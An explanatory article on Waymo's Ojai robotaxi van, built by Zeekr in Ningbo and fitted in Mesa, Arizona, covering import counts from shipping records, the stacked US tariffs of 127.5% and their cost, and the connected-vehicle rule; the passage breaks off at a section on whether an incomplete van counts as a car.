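# Chinese manufacturing of Waymo's Ojai robotaxi and US trade restrictions

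## The Ojai, its makers and the restrictions it meets

The Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi") is a battery-electric van that the American company Waymo runs as a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi. Riders hail it with a phone app, and it carries up to four of them with the driver's seat empty. Zeekr, a Chinese car brand, builds the van in the city of Ningbo and ships it to the United States as a base vehicle, which a person could drive but which has no self-driving system. At a factory in Mesa, Arizona, Waymo then adds the sensors, computers and software that it calls the Waymo Driver.

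The United States charges steep tariffs on Chinese electric cars and forbids some Chinese technology in cars. Congress is also considering a bill that would ban Chinese-built cars. Because the Ojai is a Chinese van with an American self-driving system, each of these measures affects it differently.

### The companies

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, still owns most of it. *Accelerating our global growth* (Waymo, 2026), which announced a $16 billion investment round at a $126 billion valuation, names Alphabet as the majority investor. *Waymo Confirms $16 Billion Round At $126 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026) lists more of the other participants, including venture firms such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, the fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and two investors backed by foreign governments, Mubadala Capital of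 Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore.

Geely, the Chinese car group that owns Zeekr, is a supplier to Waymo, not an owner. Waymo buys vans from Zeekr, much as it earlier bought cars from Jaguar, though headlines often call Waymo and Zeekr partners. The distinction matters because some American restrictions depend on who owns the company behind a product as well as on where the product comes from. The company that makes the van is Chinese-owned, but the company that makes the self-driving system is not.

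Sources differ slightly on which Geely company is Zeekr's direct parent. Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* names Geely Holding Group, while Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) names Geely Automobile Holdings, the group's listed carmaker. Geely controls Zeekr in either case. The group's reach extends well beyond China. Carscoops noted in 2024 that the Ojai's underbody is a version of one also used in various Volvo, Polestar, Lotus and Smart models.

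When the partnership began, Waymo described the van as "designed in Sweden specially for autonomous ride-hailing", and the engineering took place at a Geely development centre in Gothenburg. Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026) emphasises this Swedish connection. The connection matters little for trade law, since the factory and the manufacturer's owner are both Chinese.

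Waymo has never built its own cars. Waymo (2026) says that it is building "a Driver and not a vehicle", a system that it can move from one model of car to another. The Ojai carries the sixth generation of this Waymo Driver, which has 13 cameras, six radars, four lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and a set of microphones that detect sirens. Waymo put earlier generations into Chrysler Pacifica minivans and Jaguar I-Pace SUVs. Waymo avoids the cost of running a car factory this way, but its growth depends on what carmakers are willing to build and where they will build it.

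### Why Waymo needed a new vehicle

When Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced the original deal, it said up to 20,000 electric I-Paces would join Waymo's fleet in the first two years of production. Waymo took far fewer. In the summer of 2024, Jaguar Land Rover announced that the Jaguar brand would drop five of its six models. Kane (2024) reports in *Jaguar I-Pace* that production of the I-Pace, which the contract manufacturer Magna Steyr built in Austria, would stop that December.

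Waymo took its last I-Pace delivery early in 2025. That May, *Waymo Is Far From Done With The Jaguar I-Pace* (Levin, 2025) reported that the company had 1,500 of the cars in service and planned to equip another 2,000 by the end of 2026. The total of about 3,500 is less than a fifth of the number announced in 2018. *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name* (George, 2026) refers to about 1,000 more I-Paces "on order". Jaguar had stopped making them a year earlier, so these were presumably cars that Waymo already held but had not yet equipped.

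A stock of 3,500 I-Paces was too small for Waymo's plans. Spokesman Chris Bonelli told George in January 2026 that the company hoped to add more than 20 cities that year to the five it then served, and would need every vehicle it could get. By September the commercial fleet had passed 4,000 vehicles, by Axios' count, more than the I-Pace stock could have supplied.

Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership in December 2021, when Jaguar was still building the I-Pace, so the end of that car does not explain why Waymo chose Zeekr. Waymo wanted a vehicle laid out for passengers instead of a driver, with a flat floor, a low step and no pillar between the front and rear doors. It also looked forward to a cabin without a steering wheel or pedals, but the Ojai it showed in January 2026 had a steering wheel, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go* attributes to American regulations.

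The Ojai's lower cost also attracted Waymo. Electrek reports that a finished Ojai should cost less than half as much as an I-Pace robotaxi reportedly does, even with the tariffs. Waymo therefore first chose the Ojai as an improvement, and came to need it when Jaguar closed the I-Pace line.

For most of 2026, the Chinese-built Ojai van was the only new model Waymo could use to expand its passenger service. Waymo's other new vehicle is the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an electric car that Hyundai builds in Georgia and that would raise none of the same trade questions. But according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company was only beginning to let the Ioniq drive itself in July 2026, with a specialist on board. The car was still in testing in September.

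### From partnership to paid rides

Waymo and Zeekr announced their plans in December 2021, before the present tariff on Chinese electric cars and the federal rule on Chinese car technology existed. Waymo said only that the vehicles would reach American roads "in the years to come". The first few arrived in 2024, and Waymo began testing them in San Francisco. In May 2024 President Biden announced the sharp rise in tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and a Waymo spokesperson said that the company was "monitoring the China tariff situation closely", according to Carscoops. That August Waymo (2024) introduced the sixth-generation Driver, which it was already testing on public roads, and Zeekr started series production of the van in December.

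The vehicle was called the Zeekr RT until January 2026, when Waymo renamed it after Ojai, a town in southern California. Bonelli told George that Waymo changed the name because American consumers do not know the Zeekr brand well. CleanTechnica suspects that Waymo also wanted to avoid drawing attention to a Chinese manufacturer. That is plausible, but the article's only evidence is the name change itself.

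Waymo's employees were the first to ride in an Ojai without a human driver, in February 2026. The public launch is usually dated to 28 May 2026, when Waymo announced free rides for selected members of the public in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) says that those riders would be welcomed "in the coming weeks", so most of them probably took their first trip in June. Newmobility.news reported that Waymo put the number of Ojais at just over 100 in May and more than 300 by early August.

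The rides were free because Waymo did not yet have permission to charge for them in California, where a paid robotaxi service needs approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a self-driving vehicle may use public roads, and it approved the Ojai on 21 November 2025. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may collect fares, and its review took much longer. Waymo applied in January 2026. San Diego's transit authority and its taxicab committee protested the application, and in May the commission's staff asked for more information about unaccompanied children and what happens to riders during a large disruption such as a power cut.

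The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved paid driverless rides in the Ojai on 14 August, effective that day. Protesters had complained about blocked streets and trolley tracks, harm to the taxi trade and the lack of local control. The staff found that none of these complaints was a proper ground for protest, because the commission had already settled such policy questions or left them to other proceedings. None of the objections recorded in the disposition concerned the van's Chinese origin. The state agencies were judging road safety and the treatment of passengers, while the trade restrictions are federal.

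Five days later, Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in its three launch cities (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Riders could not request an Ojai, and the app might send either an Ojai or a Jaguar.

On 1 September Waymo began public service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Tampa received Jaguars, while Denver and San Diego became the first cities served only by Ojais, so Waymo's business there depended entirely on a vehicle from Ningbo. Denver was also Waymo's first market with a serious winter. Waymo had designed the new sensors, which have heaters and tiny wipers, for such conditions.

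On 6 October Waymo announced a second version of the Ojai, with a silver exterior and new seats and trim, which was then entering production in Mesa. On 14 October it opened its San Diego service to anyone with the app. In November California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways. The order concerned how the cars drive, not who built them, and followed what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", as quoted in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026).

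### Tariffs and prohibitions

Two kinds of federal measures affect the Ojai. They work in quite different ways, though news reports often describe both as "restrictions on Chinese cars".

A tariff is a tax that an importer pays to the customs service when goods arrive, usually as a percentage of their value. The importer is then free to use or sell the goods. A 100% tariff on a $30,000 van, for example, would bring the total to $60,000. A high enough tariff keeps most goods out because most buyers will not pay double. But a robotaxi company can justify the expense more easily, because it can spread the price of the van over years of fares and the van is only part of the cost of the finished robotaxi. Zeekr has shipped more than 3,200 of the vans to the United States since 2024, according to customs records that Newmobility.news cites.

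A technology restriction prohibits the import or sale of a defined type of product, and no payment makes it lawful. A company whose product fits the definition can redesign it, buy the prohibited part from another supplier, or apply for special permission if the law allows it. Disputes over tariffs concern a product's value and where it was made, whereas disputes over prohibitions concern definitions, such as which software counts as part of the self-driving system and when a part counts as Chinese.

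Bonelli told George that the Ojai would escape the kinds of restrictions that keep Chinese cars away from American consumers. He may well be right about prohibited technology, but he cannot be right about tariffs in general, because the duty on a Chinese electric car does not depend on whether the buyer is a family or a taxi company.

Two US tariffs and a connected-vehicle rule are in force. The Section 301 tariff, an extra duty imposed in response to unfair trade practices, has been 100% for Chinese electric cars since September 2024. The Section 232 tariff, a national security duty, has applied to imported cars since April 2025. The connected-vehicle rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, restricts Chinese and Russian automated driving software and systems that link a car to outside networks.

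The tariffs apply to the base vehicle, which is made in China. The connected-vehicle rule targets the systems that Waymo says it supplies itself and installs in Arizona, and the company told Axios that it therefore complies.

The Connected Vehicle Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would remove that defence by prohibiting connected vehicles made in China even when all their connectivity and self-driving software is American. The latest House text would apply the vehicle ban from 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). webindia123's *US lawmakers reach bipartisan deal to block Chinese vehicles, technology* (2026) reported that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on the bill by 5 December 2026.

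## Building the van in Ningbo and completing it in Arizona

A factory in Ningbo builds the Ojai's base vehicle, and a factory in Mesa completes it after it enters the United States, so American customs officers deal only with the base vehicle. Much of the argument over the Ojai concerns what that vehicle contains when it arrives and how many have been imported.

### Design and assembly

Geely's engineers developed the van at China Euro Vehicle Technology, a centre in Gothenburg that later became part of Zeekr's European development organisation, according to Newmobility.news. A prototype was on winter trials in Sweden by March 2022, and Zeekr presented the design publicly that November as the M-Vision concept car.

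The van uses SEA-M, a platform from Geely's Sustainable Experience Architecture (SEA) family for electric cars. A platform is the set of parts under a car's body, such as the floor structure, suspension and battery mounting, that a carmaker reuses in several models. The Ojai's closest relative is the Zeekr Mix, a family van that also has no pillar between its front and rear doors.

Newmobility.news describes the Ojai as designed from scratch as a robotaxi, but in 2021 Waymo said it would fit its system to "a version of" an electric Zeekr vehicle. The shared engineering makes commercial sense, since a few thousand robotaxis would hardly cover the cost of developing a separate platform.

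Zeekr assembles the van under the internal code CM1e, which also appears in American customs records. One electric motor, rated at 268 horsepower in filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, drives the rear wheels. The battery stores 93 kilowatt-hours. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* lists an 800-volt electrical system, but earlier vans apparently ran at 400 volts, so Zeekr may have changed the battery during production.

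In February 2025 Zeekr recalled a single van three times because it did not meet federal safety standards. It added a stop to the passenger seat's rail, replaced parts in the pillars behind the rear doors and updated the van's software. The recalls show that Zeekr, not Waymo, took responsibility for bringing the base vehicle up to American standards. They also show that, at least in early 2025, the base vehicle ran some software that Zeekr was responsible for updating.

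### The Mesa plant

The vans arrive by ship at the Port of Los Angeles and then go on to Mesa, a suburb of Phoenix. Waymo runs its plant there with Magna, the Canadian car-parts company whose Austrian subsidiary built the I-Pace.

In *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025), Waymo said the plant covered 239,000 square feet (about 22,000 square metres) and had created hundreds of jobs. The plant's first big task was to equip Waymo's remaining I-Paces. Waymo planned to start on the Zeekr van later in 2025 and expected to handle several models at once.

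Waymo calls the Mesa site an "integration plant". This is more exact than "final assembly" or "production", the terms many news reports use, because the van already has its body, seats, battery and motor when it arrives. Workers add the sensors and computers of the Waymo Driver. Waymo then has to check that everything works together and prepare the vehicle for service.

Waymo reorganised this last stage to save time and money. It said in May 2025 that a vehicle for the Phoenix fleet could drive itself out of the factory and pick up its first passenger less than 30 minutes later. Vehicles for other cities had to travel to a local depot first, but could begin work within hours of arriving. The plant was then equipping I-Paces, a model Waymo had known for years, so the first Ojais may well have taken longer.

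If the supply of vans stopped, Waymo's options would depend partly on how closely the Waymo Driver is tied to the van. Newmobility.news reports that Waymo engineered its sixth-generation hardware around the Zeekr platform, and suggests that giving up the Ojai might cost more than paying the tariffs. Axios describes the system as modular and able to move to other vehicles, including the Hyundai Ioniq 5. These accounts are compatible because Waymo can reuse its sensors, computers and software in another car, but must still work out where to mount them and how to connect them to the new car's brakes and steering. It must then test the result, as it was still doing with the Ioniq 5 in September 2026.

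### Which parts come from whom

Neither company appears to have published a parts list, so outsiders must infer who supplies what from announcements and press reports. Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US* gives the simplest breakdown, with Zeekr supplying the sheet metal, battery and cabin, and Waymo the sensors and computers. The Waymo Driver in the Ojai has 42% fewer sensors than the previous generation, which reduces equipment costs and installation work.

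That simple version leaves out the steering and brakes, which in a sense belong to both halves of the vehicle. The Waymo Driver steers and brakes by sending electronic commands, so the van must have steering and brakes that respond to them. A person can drive the base vehicle, so this equipment must be in place before the van reaches Mesa. But carmakers usually buy such parts from specialist suppliers, and the suppliers for the Ojai are not public. It is also not public whether Waymo modifies the steering and brakes in Arizona, or how much.

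The table separates what the companies or news outlets have reported from what follows only by inference.

| Part | Who installs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Body, cabin and battery | Zeekr | Reported by Electrek |
| Motor | Zeekr | Part of the drivable van |
| Steering and brakes | Zeekr, almost certainly | Inference; suppliers not public |
| Controllers for the battery, motor and airbags | Zeekr, almost certainly | Inference; suppliers and software not public |
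| Cameras, lidars and radars | Waymo | Waymo's account |
| Self-driving computers and software | Waymo | Waymo's account |
| Modems and other links to outside networks | Waymo | Waymo's account to Axios; suppliers not public |
| Passenger screens | Unclear | Cabin is Zeekr's, but the screens also serve Waymo's ride controls |

Even the rows based on Waymo's account do not establish where each part came from. In 2025 Waymo said that it designs and assembles its self-driving technology in the United States, which makes it responsible for the system as a whole. But a company can truthfully say that it designs and assembles a camera in the United States even if the lens and chip come from abroad, because assembly is only the last step in making a component.

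The modem matters because it connects the car to the mobile phone network, and the connected-vehicle rule restricts such links. Waymo told Axios that it installs its own connectivity technology in Arizona. "Its own" presumably means that Waymo chooses and controls the equipment rather than makes it, since few companies make modems.

### What the van lacks on arrival

According to Axios, Waymo says that Zeekr supplies only the basic vehicle and that Waymo adds the driving and communication technology. News outlets have expanded on this short statement in different ways.

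Electrek reports that the vans arrive without Chinese connectivity hardware and sensors. Gizmodo describes them as stripped-down and disconnected, without the sensors, computers and self-driving technology that would raise concerns under the American rules. Newmobility.news writes that they lack the equipment "that could fall foul of American restrictions". These last two descriptions are narrower than Electrek's, and vans that fit them could still have other sensors and computers.

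The vans almost certainly leave China with some sensors and computers. American safety standards require new passenger vehicles to have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. It needs sensors to measure how fast each wheel is turning and a computer to decide when to brake. An electric van also needs electronics to manage its battery and regulate its motor before it can be driven off the ship. The sensors and computers described as missing must therefore be the ones that observe the road for the self-driving system and run it.

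Electrek's claim that the car has had its Chinese "brains" removed is misleading. Some of the van's electronics must remain, and the 2025 software recall supports this. "Removed" also suggests that Zeekr installs a complete set of connected equipment and somebody then takes it out. Zeekr builds this van for Waymo, so it would be simpler to leave the equipment out from the start, and Waymo's description of a "basic vehicle" fits that better.

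Waymo has not published a list of the controllers that remain in the base vehicle, their makers or the origin of their software. It is also unclear whether the van keeps any short-range radios, such as a receiver for an electronic key, which could exchange signals with a nearby device without connecting the van to a mobile network. A vehicle can be "disconnected" in the sense that Waymo needs for its legal argument and still contain a good deal of Chinese electronics, though whether that is dangerous is disputed separately.

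### How the imports were counted

Waymo has not announced how many vans it has bought from Zeekr. The best-known figure comes from shipping documents that the trade-data company ImportGenius analysed for a Forbes article of 2 August 2026. ImportGenius found that more than 3,200 CM1e vans had been shipped through the Port of Los Angeles since 2024, more than 2,600 of them in 2026.

The documents were bills of lading, which shipping companies issue when they accept cargo. A bill of lading typically describes the goods, their quantity, the sender, the ports and the consignee (the party that is to receive the goods). US customs collects this information for cargo that arrives by sea and makes much of it public, and ImportGenius and its competitors turn the data into searchable records. A bill of lading is therefore good evidence that a certain number of vans arrived at a certain port, but not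 of what happened to them afterwards.

The figure of 3,200 is a minimum because, according to Newmobility.news, ImportGenius counted only documents that explicitly identify Zeekr or the vehicle model. The search would miss a bill that described the cargo only as "electric vehicles", and there is no way to estimate from the records how many vehicles, if any, it missed.

The link to Waymo is an inference. CleanTechnica quotes the website CarNewsChina as saying that the records "do not identify Waymo as the consignee", and Waymo has not confirmed the total. Importers can ask US customs to withhold their names from the public data, so a missing name is not suspicious in itself, but the documents alone cannot prove who received the vans or paid the duty on them.

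The inference is nevertheless strong. Zeekr has no other known American customer for this vehicle and does not sell cars to the American public. Witnesses have also seen hundreds of the vans at Waymo's plant in Mesa. Only an undisclosed second buyer ordering in large numbers would weaken the inference much. Some coverage, such as AutoTechInsight's summary of the Forbes article, still presents Waymo's role as fact. The summary also calls the vans robotaxis, which they do not become until Waymo has equipped them.

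About 600 vans arrived in 2024 and 2025 combined, compared with an average of about 370 a month in the first seven months of 2026.

MoffettNathanson, a Wall Street research firm that follows shipping data, considers Waymo on track to import 5,000 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026, according to Axios, which cites TechCrunch. The 5,000 probably includes the vans that arrived before 2026, though Axios's wording is unclear. Five more months at 370 vans a month would add about 1,850 to the 3,200 already counted, for a total of just over 5,000. To import 5,000 in 2026 alone, Waymo would have needed to increase imports to about 480 a month from August onwards.

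On the first reading, the projection assumes only that vans keep arriving at the same rate. It is a forecast, not a count. No newer tally of the shipments seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether Waymo is reaching that total.

### Imports and vans in service

Waymo had just over 300 Ojais in service with early-access riders in early August, less than a tenth of the imports that ImportGenius had counted. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) still put the number at about 300 when the service opened to everyone later that month.

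Many of the others were in Mesa. Electrek reported in August that nearly 1,000 Ojais were at the factory and that Waymo had already converted hundreds. Gizmodo cites another Electrek report of more than 600 finished robotaxis outside the plant, apparently ready to leave. CleanTechnica and AutoTechInsight put the number of vans seen there that month at around 500. The counts probably differ because observers counted on different days and counted different things. Some may have included vans still awaiting their equipment, and others only the vans in view.

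If nearly 1,000 were in Mesa and 300 were in service, about 1,900 of the 3,200 vans were elsewhere. Some were surely test vehicles, and others may have been at ports, in storage or at depots in cities where Waymo had not yet launched. Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) calls their whereabouts "anyone's guess", and nothing published since has established where they were.

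One plausible explanation for such a large stock is ordinary delay. Waymo could not charge for rides in California until 14 August, and it had little reason to put thousands of vans on the road before then. It also had to equip each van, and in 2025 it was still planning the automated assembly line that would speed up the work. Waymo expects the Mesa plant to turn out "tens of thousands" of vehicles a year at full capacity. Even at 10,000 a year, the plant could equip 3,200 vans in about four months, so it was probably running well below that level, or Waymo was holding vans back, or both.

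The second explanation is that Waymo feared a ban on Chinese-built vehicles and was importing vans while it still could. Electrek writes that the company was "stockpiling them fast". But Waymo also needed a large stock for the cities it planned to open that autumn. The shipping records are consistent with either motive, and Waymo may have had both.

The gap had probably narrowed by the autumn, though only rough estimates are possible. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put Waymo's October fleet at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles of all types. Electrek had counted roughly 3,700 I-Paces in August. If Waymo had kept all of those in service, between 300 and 800 of the October fleet would have been Ojais. At the earlier pace, imports would have reached about 4,000 by then, so even on the higher estimate, only about one imported van in five would have been carrying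 passengers.

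## What the tariffs cost and whether Waymo avoided them

A Chinese-built electric van that enters the United States in late 2026 is subject to a duty of 127.5% of its customs value, which is normally the price the importer pays for it. The duty on a $38,000 van is therefore $48,450. Some reports give a rate of 102.5%, which is out of date. Under customs law, Waymo cannot avoid the tariffs by importing an incomplete vehicle, though other reports imply that it does, and indirect evidence suggests that it pays them in full.

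### How the rate reaches 127.5%

The United States charges an ordinary duty of 2.5% on imported passenger cars. Jaguar's I-Pace came from Austria, and only this duty applied to it for almost all the years Waymo was buying it.

Most of the duty on the Ojai comes from the Section 301 tariff, which the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, imposes under the Trade Act of 1974. The Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods followed an investigation of China's practices on technology transfer, intellectual property and innovation, according to Thomson Reuters' *USTR finalizes the China section 301 review* (2024). Chinese electric cars had carried an extra 25% duty since 2018.

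In May 2024 the Trade Representative proposed raising that 25% tariff to 100%, as part of increases covering about $18 billion of trade a year, according to EY (2024). The office received more than 1,100 public comments, according to JD Supra's *USTR Finalizes Action on New and Increased Section 301 Tariffs*, and left the rate for electric cars as proposed. White & Case note that the increases were due on 1 August 2024 but were delayed until 27 September because the office needed more time to review the comments.

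President Trump added a 25% tariff on cars imported from any country, starting 3 April 2025, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Automobiles and Automobile Parts Into the United States* (Federal Register, 2025), counts minivans among passenger vehicles and imposes the tariff "in addition to any other duties".

Each percentage applies to the same customs value, so the total is 2.5 + 100 + 25 = 127.5%. Later that April, Trump ordered an end to stacking some of the new tariffs on the same goods. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing Certain Tariffs on Imported Articles* (2025), exempts cars from the separate duties on steel and aluminium. But it expressly allows the ordinary duty and the Section 301 tariff on top of the car tariff, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Updated Guidance* (2025) gives importers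 the same rule.

The 102.5% figure leaves out the Section 232 tariff. CleanTechnica and AutoTechInsight both use it. AutoTechInsight credits its story to Forbes, but according to Carscoops, Forbes gave 127.5%. Axios quotes a TechTimes estimate of about $78,000 for a van after tariffs, which also appears to be based on the lower rate. Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Bringing Chinese EVs to American Streets* is vaguer but correct, citing a 100% tariff "on top of other import duties".

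The government later reduced the car tariff for some allies, including Japan and the European Union. Forbes still used a rate of 127.5% for Chinese cars in August 2026, which suggests that China had received no such reduction.

### The emergency tariffs and the Supreme Court

In 2025 Trump also imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives presidents wide powers during a national emergency. The highest rate was 145%, on certain Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. That rate combined two emergency duties, only one of which applied to cars.

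The larger of the two was the "reciprocal" tariff, which Trump justified by the trade deficit. It exempted cars already subject to the Section 232 car tariff. The smaller was a duty on Chinese goods, which Trump justified by China's part in the supply of fentanyl, and it had no such exemption. The April 2025 order on overlapping tariffs lists it among the duties an importer could still owe on top of the car tariff. The fentanyl duty was 10% from 4 February 2025, 20% from 4 March and 10% again from 10 November.

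On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the 1977 law does not allow a president to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump ended the emergency duties the same day, but his order left duties under Sections 232 and 301 in place (The White House, 2026, *Ending Certain Tariff Actions*). The duty on a Chinese electric car therefore fell by 10 percentage points, to 127.5%.

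The total depends on when a van arrived:

| Date of entry | Ordinary duty | Section 301 | Section 232 | Fentanyl duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 27 September 2024 | 2.5% | 25% | none | none | 27.5% |
| 27 September 2024 to 3 February 2025 | 2.5% | 100% | none | none | 102.5% |
| 4 February to 2 April 2025 | 2.5% | 100% | none | 10%, then 20% | 112.5%, then 122.5% |
| 3 April 2025 to late February 2026 | 2.5% | 100% | 25% | 20%, then 10% | 147.5%, then 137.5% |
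| Since late February 2026 | 2.5% | 100% | 25% | none | 127.5% |

So the 102.5% total was correct for only about four months. Zeekr started series production of the van in December 2024, and few vans could have reached California before that period ended.

Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a temporary 10% surcharge on most imports, which ran from 24 February to 24 July 2026. The surcharge did not affect the Ojai, because the proclamation in the Federal Register (2026) exempts passenger vehicles and, separately, goods subject to a Section 232 tariff.

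The total tariff after July is less certain. As the surcharge expired, the US government introduced new Section 301 duties of 10% to 12.5% on goods from dozens of economies, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). If these duties cover Chinese cars, the total would now be 137.5% to 140%. Forbes published its 127.5% figure nine days after they began, so either cars are exempt, as they were from the surcharge, or Forbes had not counted the new duties. The exemption seems more likely.

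In late November the US government proposed another round of tariffs. The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists China among 14 economies facing increases of 15% to 20%. It is again unclear whether cars would be exempt. A further 20% tariff would add $7,600 to the cost of a $38,000 van.

The 100% tariff looks secure for now. The Trade Representative began a statutory four-year review of the China tariffs in May 2026 and confirmed on 7 October that they would continue during the review. The office set no date for a decision, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Keeps 100% Tariff on Covered EVs From China During Trade Review* (2026).

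### The price of a finished Ojai

Neither Waymo nor Zeekr has published the price of the base vehicle, so every calculation relies on an outside estimate. Most use about $38,000. Carscoops, summarising Forbes, attributes this figure to the value on US import declarations. But customs keeps individual importers' declarations confidential, and public shipping records do not normally include a price, so it is unclear how Forbes arrived at the number. Newmobility.news uses $39,000 and calls it hypothetical.

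The cost figures for Waymo's equipment are also outside estimates. Forbes puts the sixth-generation Waymo Driver at about $25,000 per vehicle, and TechTimes puts it at about $20,000. The table applies both duty rates to the same van.

| | At 102.5% (out of date) | At 127.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle (outside estimate) | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Ordinary duty | $950 | $950 |
| Section 301 tariff | $38,000 | $38,000 |
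| Section 232 tariff | not included | $9,500 |
| Base vehicle after duty | $76,950 | $86,450 |
| Waymo's equipment (outside estimates) | $20,000 to $25,000 | $20,000 to $25,000 |
| Finished vehicle | $96,950 to $101,950 | $106,450 to $111,450 |

These totals leave out shipping from China and the labour of installing the equipment in Mesa. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* quotes a higher Morgan Stanley figure of roughly $125,000 for a finished Ojai, and these omissions may partly explain the difference.

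Morgan Stanley estimates that the I-Pace robotaxi cost about $200,000, and Carscoops gives a similar figure. At that price, the Ojai saves Waymo $75,000 to $95,000 per vehicle, even after the tariffs. It would cost slightly more than half as much as an I-Pace, or over 60% as much on Morgan Stanley's numbers. Electrek's claim that it costs less than half as much therefore slightly overstates the savings, unless the I-Pace cost well over $200,000.

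There is some reason to doubt the $200,000 figure. The Next Web gives $75,000 for the Jaguar itself. It also expects the new Waymo Driver to cost less than $20,000, more than 50% less than the previous generation, which would put the old equipment at around $40,000. Together, the car and equipment come to about $115,000, and the article doesn't account for the other $85,000. Installation and testing must explain some of it, and the sensors on the earliest cars may have cost far more than those on later ones.

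If an I-Pace robotaxi cost about $115,000, the tariffs have eliminated nearly all of the Ojai's price advantage, but if it cost $200,000, the Ojai is still much cheaper even with the tariffs. Without any duty, an Ojai would cost between $58,000 and $63,000 on the same assumptions, well below either estimate for the I-Pace.

With the I-Pace out of production, the more useful comparison for future purchases is the American-built Hyundai Ioniq 5, which owes no import duty as a finished car. The 2026 model's US list price started at about $35,000. Adding $25,000 of equipment would bring the total to around $60,000, far less than an Ojai with duty, though Waymo's actual price and equipment costs could be quite different. The Ioniq is still in testing, so paying the duty on the Ojai is partly a way to get a new vehicle now.

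The duty is modest when spread over a robotaxi's working life. The Next Web reports that Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2026, when its fleet consisted almost entirely of its roughly 3,700 I-Paces. That is about 19 rides per vehicle per day. If an Ojai kept up that pace for an assumed five years, the $48,450 duty would come to about $1.40 per ride. The cost per ride would be higher for a van that sat in a car park in Mesa for several months.

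### The duty on 3,200 vans

At $48,450 per van, the duties on the 3,200 vans counted in shipping records would have totaled about $155 million. This is an upper bound for the three duties now in force, because some of the vans arrived when the rates were lower. The duty was $10,450 on a van that entered before 27 September 2024, and $38,950, excluding the fentanyl duty, on one that entered between then and 3 April 2025.

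The total is probably close to the upper bound. More than 2,600 of the vans arrived in 2026, after both increases, and the duty on these alone would have been about $126 million. If the other 600 all arrived before the Section 232 tariff began, the total would still be $149 million. Only test vehicles could have entered at the old 27.5% rate, since series production had not started. Some of those may have been exempt, because US law allows companies to import limited numbers of prototypes duty-free for testing.

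The fentanyl duty added $3,800 to $7,600 to the tariffs owed on each van that arrived between February 2025 and February 2026, which could have totaled about $7 million across the fleet. The importer may be able to recover that money because the Supreme Court found that the president had no power to impose the duty.

All of these totals assume a customs value of $38,000 and would change in proportion to it. They would also be higher if the shipping records missed some vans.

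A bill of $155 million is about 1% of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in early 2026. If imports reach the 5,000 vans that MoffettNathanson projects by the end of the year, the bill will be about $242 million.

### The claim that Waymo avoided the tariffs

The idea that Waymo imports incomplete vans to avoid the tariffs seems to come from articles that discuss the tariffs and the technology rule together. For example, Gizmodo's August 2026 article describes the 100% tariff, then the restrictions on Chinese car technology, and then presents "stripped-down, disconnected" vans as Waymo's solution. The equipment that the article lists as missing matters only to the technology rule, but a reader could easily conclude that leaving it out avoids the tariffs too. The article also says that importing the vans seems to make financial sense for Waymo "even with the steep tariffs".

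InsideEVs's January coverage of the CES technology show was similarly ambiguous. It mentioned high tariffs and technology restrictions together, then reported Waymo's statement that it complies with US rules by shipping only base vehicles. Complying with a tariff means paying it, so the statement makes sense only as an answer to the technology restrictions. Axios also connected the base vehicle to the technology rule alone, and described the van as "subject to huge tariffs".

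Forbes also reported in August 2026, according to Carscoops and Electrek, that Waymo kept importing vans while paying tariffs of about 127.5%. Santana (2026), in *Waymo imported 3,200 Chinese-built Zeekr EVs through the Port of LA*, repeats the rate and concludes that Waymo must think the vehicles are worth the cost.

The Next Web accepts that the 100% tariff applies but says that Waymo imports "stripped-down bodies rather than finished consumer vehicles", so the tariff applies to a value of only $10,000 to $20,000. If that were true, the duty at 127.5% would be $12,750 to $25,500 per van, about a quarter to a half of the amount calculated above.

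This claim confuses two ways of paying less duty. An importer can avoid a duty entirely by importing something in a different customs category, or it can pay the same rate on something cheaper and so owe less. Neither is illegal in itself, but the first would work only if the van did not count as a car.

### Whether an incomplete van counts as a car

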